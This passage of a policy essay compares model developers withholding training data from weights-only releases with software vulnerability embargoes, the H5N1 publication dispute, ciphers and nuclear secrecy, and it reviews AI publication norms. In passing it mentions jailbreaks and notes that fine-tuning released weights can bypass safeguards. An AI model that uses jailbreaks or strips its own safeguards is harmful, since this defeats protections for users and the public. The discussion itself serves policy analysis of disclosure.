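| Software flaw | Details of the flaw | Everyone except the software's maintainers and invited helpers | Until a fix is ready, often with a limit of 90 days | The finder and the maintainers, by agreement |
| Two papers on H5N1 bird flu, 2011–12 | Details of the method | Everyone without an approved need for them | Several months, until the official advice changed | The journals and the funder, advised by a US board; later also the Dutch government |
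| Cipher | The key | Everyone except the people exchanging messages | As long as the messages need protection | The users |
| Nuclear weapon | Its design and production methods | Everyone without clearance | Indefinitely, unless officials declassify them | Governments |
| Weights-only release | Training data and code | Nearly everyone outside the company | Usually with no end date | The developer |

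In other dual-use fields, the withheld information is something an attacker badly needs. A developer that publishes a model's weights has already released what most misusers need, and withholds only the training data and code used to produce them.

### Software flaws and the time to fix them

People who find a security flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure. The finder privately tells whoever maintains the software, the maintainer prepares a fix, and the details come out once users can install it. If the flaw affects several companies, the companies keep it under embargo until an agreed date. jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) explains that otherwise the first company's fix could reveal the flaw to attackers while the other companies' customers were still exposed.

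Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, gives a maximum embargo of 90 days for the large open-source projects whose security reports he helps coordinate. Complicated cases can take longer. According to TechTarget's *Huge coordinated vulnerability disclosure needed for Meltdown*, dozens of organisations spent almost six months preparing to disclose Meltdown and Spectre, two sets of flaws in computer processors. They still had to publish in a hurry because outsiders had begun to guess the details and post demonstration code.

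Security specialists have long argued about coordinated disclosure. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) recounts that many practitioners wanted full disclosure so that defenders would know about the danger, while software companies and emergency response teams preferred to coordinate. But both sides expect the details to come out eventually, so coordinated disclosure does not support withholding training data indefinitely with no fix in preparation.

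The practice of keeping software flaws private until they are fixed gives more support to delaying a model's weights, provided there is a specific flaw, someone responsible for it, and a fix that users can install. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme, met these conditions when participants found flaws in particular programs and reported them. Even then, the private period applies to the flaws, while the developer is deciding when to release the model. Once users have installed a fix, the details of the old flaw are of little use against them, but attackers can keep using a published model to find new flaws, including in software written after its release.

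Many harms from AI have no equivalent of a software maintainer. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, asks in *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* whom a researcher should warn about a new way to make realistic fake video. The weakness is in human eyesight, which nobody can patch. The researcher could warn people who work on detecting fake video, but anyone can claim to do that work, and checking such claims takes time and invites accusations of gatekeeping. Looking for the right people might also mean announcing the technique.

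A model can also have flaws of its own, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting it to answer requests it should refuse. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, outsiders often have no way to report these to the developer. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws or incidents. Eight coordinated with other organisations, nine allowed public disclosure, and three let people report anonymously. Some jailbreaks work on many companies' models, so someone who finds one may have to report it several times. Longpre and colleagues built a tool that can send a single report to several organisations.

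Better reporting would help most with hosted models, since developers cannot fix downloaded copies. Someone who has the weights and wants to misuse them also has little need for a secret jailbreak, because fine-tuning can bypass the same safeguards.

AI is now making embargoes harder to keep, even for ordinary software. In spring 2026, a researcher privately reported a serious Linux kernel flaw known as Dirty Frag. Someone noticed the fix in the project's public code, and another researcher used it to identify the flaw and write a working attack. He published on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end. According to jericho.blog, such failures will probably become more common, because people using the same AI tools will find the same flaws independently.

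Stanley says the volume of incoming reports is already causing more accidental leaks. He had considered making reports public on arrival so that more people could help with fixes. His colleagues replied that finding a flaw with AI still takes time and money, and that new information takes about six months to reach public models, longer than a 90-day embargo. He decided to keep using embargoes for now, but only where necessary.

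Legal controls can also make defenders' work harder. In 2013, countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added software for breaking into computers to their list of restricted goods. Critics say such rules hinder routine work, such as sharing details of software flaws across borders. Rules for model weights could create similar problems for security teams that rely on open models.

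### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, two research groups showed that the H5N1 bird flu virus could become able to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier led the group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin. Scientists had not known whether this was possible, so the finding mattered for pandemic planning. The groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

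The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had to advise on whether publication was safe. In October, eight members began receiving copies by courier, with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the board joined the discussion over five and a half weeks, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The board recommended that the journals publish the main findings but omit details that could help someone repeat the work to cause harm.

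This advice, given in December, was not binding. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, agreed with it, and the journals held the papers, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Richards's *A Call to Stop H5N1 Research* reports that 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary two-month pause in such research in January 2012.

The board met again in late March to consider revised versions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further clarification. The majority gave three main reasons:

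- The revised papers did not appear to give anyone the means to cause harm in the near term.
- The findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains.
- Withholding them could damage the international cooperation that pandemic planning depends on.

The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse immediately, while its benefits would take longer. The board had also considered unpublished data and a classified briefing, so outsiders could not fully check why it had changed its mind. Richards's *Flu Review Criticized* reports that a board member, Michael Osterholm, criticised the process in a letter to the NIH.

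The NIH accepted the new advice on 20 April. Meanwhile, the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). The government later gave permission, and both papers were published by the end of June.

The board originally planned a partial release, which needed structured access to work. The journals had agreed in principle to cut the details if the US government developed a suitable mechanism for sharing them, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. In March the board was still calling for a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who needed them for public health. AI developers who withhold training data face the same problem, because auditors need a way to examine the data.

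The comparison fails because the H5N1 researchers and the developers of weights-only models withheld different things. The hazard in the H5N1 papers was the method, which only people with specialist skills and a suitable laboratory could use. The viruses themselves stayed in secure laboratories. In a weights-only release, the developer publishes the finished product and withholds the method. The equivalent in biology would have been to give samples of the virus to anyone who asked while cutting the methods section from the paper. Most open-weight models are far less dangerous than such a virus, but if one were as dangerous, withholding the method would be the wrong precaution.

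A developer following the board's original advice would describe what its model can do but withhold the weights and training details, roughly as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

The board also concluded that researchers should identify risks early, before a paper is ready for publication. For a model, that means before training, when the developer can still remove hazardous text from the data.

### When the training data is the hazard

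Some biological data does resemble the details the board wanted to cut. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting data into five levels by how much it could help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. The lowest level would cover the vast majority of biological data and have no restrictions. The highest would cover data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous.

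Researchers would send their programs to a secure computing environment holding the most sensitive data, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers already use similar systems for patient records, although not for training very large models. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak, when rapid sharing could save lives.

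Bloomfield and colleagues argue that tiered controls on sensitive data could make it safer to publish a model's weights, because attackers would find it harder to get the data they need for harmful fine-tuning. This is the strongest argument for withholding data from the public, and it applies whether or not anyone has trained a model on the data. But the proposal focuses on new data, and much of the older data is already public. It also assumes that models need the more sensitive kinds of data to gain the most dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already make relevant predictions from simpler data, and that the levels of control would need revision if this proved widely true.

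The argument supports controlling a few specialist datasets, but it is almost no reason to withhold the web pages, books and computer code that make up most of a language model's training data.

### Ciphers and bombs

Cryptographers try to design ciphers that stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about how they work except the key, a short secret. This rule is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after the Dutch linguist who published it in 1883. Users can quickly replace a stolen key, but many people have to know a cipher's design and replacing it is expensive, so a system that relies on a secret design can fail badly after one leak. Publishing the design also lets outside experts look for weaknesses before an enemy exploits them.

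For AI, the principle suggests asking whether a safeguard would still work if attackers had read the training data and code. Removing hazardous text before training does fairly well on this test, because an attacker who knows what is missing still has to supply it. A filter that depends on a secret keyword list does badly, because one leak would defeat it.

However, the principle doesn't show that publishing weights is safe. A cipher's users keep a key secret from the enemy, but someone who downloads a model has everything needed to run and change it, so there is no key left to protect. When a model is hosted, its weights are one of the secrets, but they make a poor key because the developer can't easily replace them after a leak. The principle also concerns designs, so it doesn't address whether a developer should publish private information in its training data.

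Governments treat nuclear weapons in the opposite way. Under the US policy known as "born secret", officials classify sensitive nuclear information by default and release it only after a formal review. Partnership on AI notes that some people doubt whether such a broad restriction is constitutional. The secrecy is more useful because someone who obtained a bomb design would still need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce. But models spread cheaply once their weights are public, as *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out.

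Training data resembles a bomb design only for groups that could afford to train a large model. They could use the data and their own chips to build a new model, much as a bomb maker uses a design and uranium. For everyone else, the comparison fails once the developer has published the weights, because classifying a bomb's blueprints would achieve little if anyone could pick up a finished bomb. For ordinary misusers, secret training data is more like a cipher's secret design, because the secrecy hinders outside experts more than attackers.

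Nuclear secrecy also had a mixed record. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One describes how the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret before the atomic bomb existed, with limited or ambiguous success. Another describes how Soviet spies got information out of the Manhattan Project, and concludes that even with such tight security, rival AI teams would stay close behind the leader. A third argues that secrecy can worsen an organisation's own deliberations and destroy the trust that cooperation requires.

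Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison can still be useful, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is informative. That is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't justify copying a particular rule. One of the works Hatz reviewed found no direct nuclear parallel to the public release of trained weights, a step that could undermine attempts to control AI by controlling chips. Nuclear precedents therefore give the least guidance on a developer's decision to publish weights.

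### Who can use the knowledge, and how fast defences change

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to compare fields without assuming that they are alike. Published research can help people misuse a technology and can also help others protect against misuse. Which effect is larger depends on several questions:

1. Would attackers or defenders get the knowledge anyway, for example by discovering it themselves?
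2. Can each side understand the knowledge and put it to use?
3. Would publication lead more people to work on a defence?
4. Is an effective defence possible?
5. How hard and expensive is it to get that defence to everyone who needs it?

Publishing a software flaw is often the better choice, because attackers may find it anyway, many people can work on a fix, and a maintainer can send the fix to users over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers have borrowed this conclusion from computer security without showing that the same conditions hold for AI. Biological defences such as vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute. Defending against persuasive fake video might mean changing how people decide what to believe.

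The table applies these questions to the parts of a model release, using the evidence from earlier sections.

| Question | Weights | Training data | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would misusers get it anyway? | Only if a similar model is available | Often, for web text; rarely, for private or specialist collections | Often, since good public recipes exist |
| Can misusers use it? | Yes, and fine-tuning is cheap | Rarely, unless the text itself is harmful | Only with the money for a large training run |
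| What can defenders and examiners do with it? | Measure how dangerous the model can become; run it privately during an attack | Find illegal, private or planted material and leaked test questions | Find which step of training caused a flaw |
| Is there a defence or fix? | For software flaws, usually; for fraud and fake images, only partly | Yes, the developer can clean the data | Yes, the developer can change the training |
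| Does the fix reach everyone? | Slowly, and old copies of the model remain | Only later models and people who replace their copy | Only later models |

Releasing weights is riskiest when a model can cause serious harm that has no quick fix, because many people can misuse the weights at once while defenders may need years to adapt. Delaying release helps defenders mainly when the harm can be fixed.

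The case for releasing ordinary training data and code is much stronger, because few misusers can afford to train a model with them, while examiners can often learn something useful without repeating the training. The exceptions are harmful or private datasets, which people can misuse without training a large model, and any training recipe much more advanced than the public ones.

These answers can change because falling costs will let more people follow a published recipe, as happened with the smallest GPT-2. But by the time an old recipe becomes cheap to follow, people can usually download a better model.

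The framework does not specify how to weigh its questions, so two people could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about a release. It was also designed for scientific knowledge, whereas weights are a working tool as well as information, as Shevlane later stressed in his work on structured access. Someone can misuse a model without understanding how it works, so the case for publishing weights is weaker than the case for publishing an idea that is equally dangerous in expert hands.

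### Publication norms for AI

GPT-2 started much of the debate about publication norms, the shared expectations about what researchers should publish and when. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes a dinner that Partnership on AI and OpenAI held in March 2019 to discuss whether reviewing AI research before publication could work.

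Partnership on AI then drew up options for researchers, and suggests they consider a model, its training data and its code separately. It argues that restricting the data may stop people with harmful aims from training capable systems of their own. A researcher could instead publish a small sample of the data for checking results, or an encrypted dataset for verifying certain facts about the model. Code can also vary in risk, because a program that trains a model on one chip is less useful for misuse than one that runs easily on hundreds.

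Some of its options concern timing: a researcher could announce a publication date in advance, or wait for a particular event, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. A fixed date could suit training data, since the developer could choose one by which the training recipe would have lost most of its commercial value.

The guidance also describes how such policies can go wrong. A competitor might launch a similar system during a delay, before anyone has prepared a defence. A student might rebuild a withheld system from the parts its developer thought were safe to publish. A company might adopt an overly restrictive policy to protect its intellectual property and claim to be acting responsibly. Withholding important components also makes it harder for others to reproduce the research.

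It has been hard to turn these ideas into common rules. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), which held two public consultations with Partnership on AI, put this down to the fragmented way in which people fund and carry out AI research. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations:

- Researchers should report more about their work, including its possible harms and the computing power it took.
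- They should discuss those harms openly with colleagues.
- Research leaders should review possible harms early in a project.
- They should commend people who point out harms.
- Conferences and journals should have reviewers check whether a paper deals with its possible harms.
- They should review high-risk papers separately.

Reporting the computing power used to train a model bears directly on misuse because it shows roughly what someone else would have to spend to train a similar one. But conferences and journals have little influence over most model releases. In the H5N1 dispute, a funder and two journals could hold up the papers. An AI company that pays for its own research can post a model's weights online without asking a funder or a journal.

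*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) focuses on what outsiders can check. It proposes four levels of disclosure that separate openness about evidence from openness about capability. At one level, researchers share weights, prompts or test records with approved people who try to replicate the work. At another, they publicly register that they are withholding something and why, then release it when the risk has fallen or defences exist. The full requirements apply to claims that will inform deployment or regulatory decisions, and exploratory work has lighter ones.

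A developer could register which parts of its training data it was withholding and why, name the date or event after which it would publish them, and let approved researchers check its safety claims against the data in the meantime.
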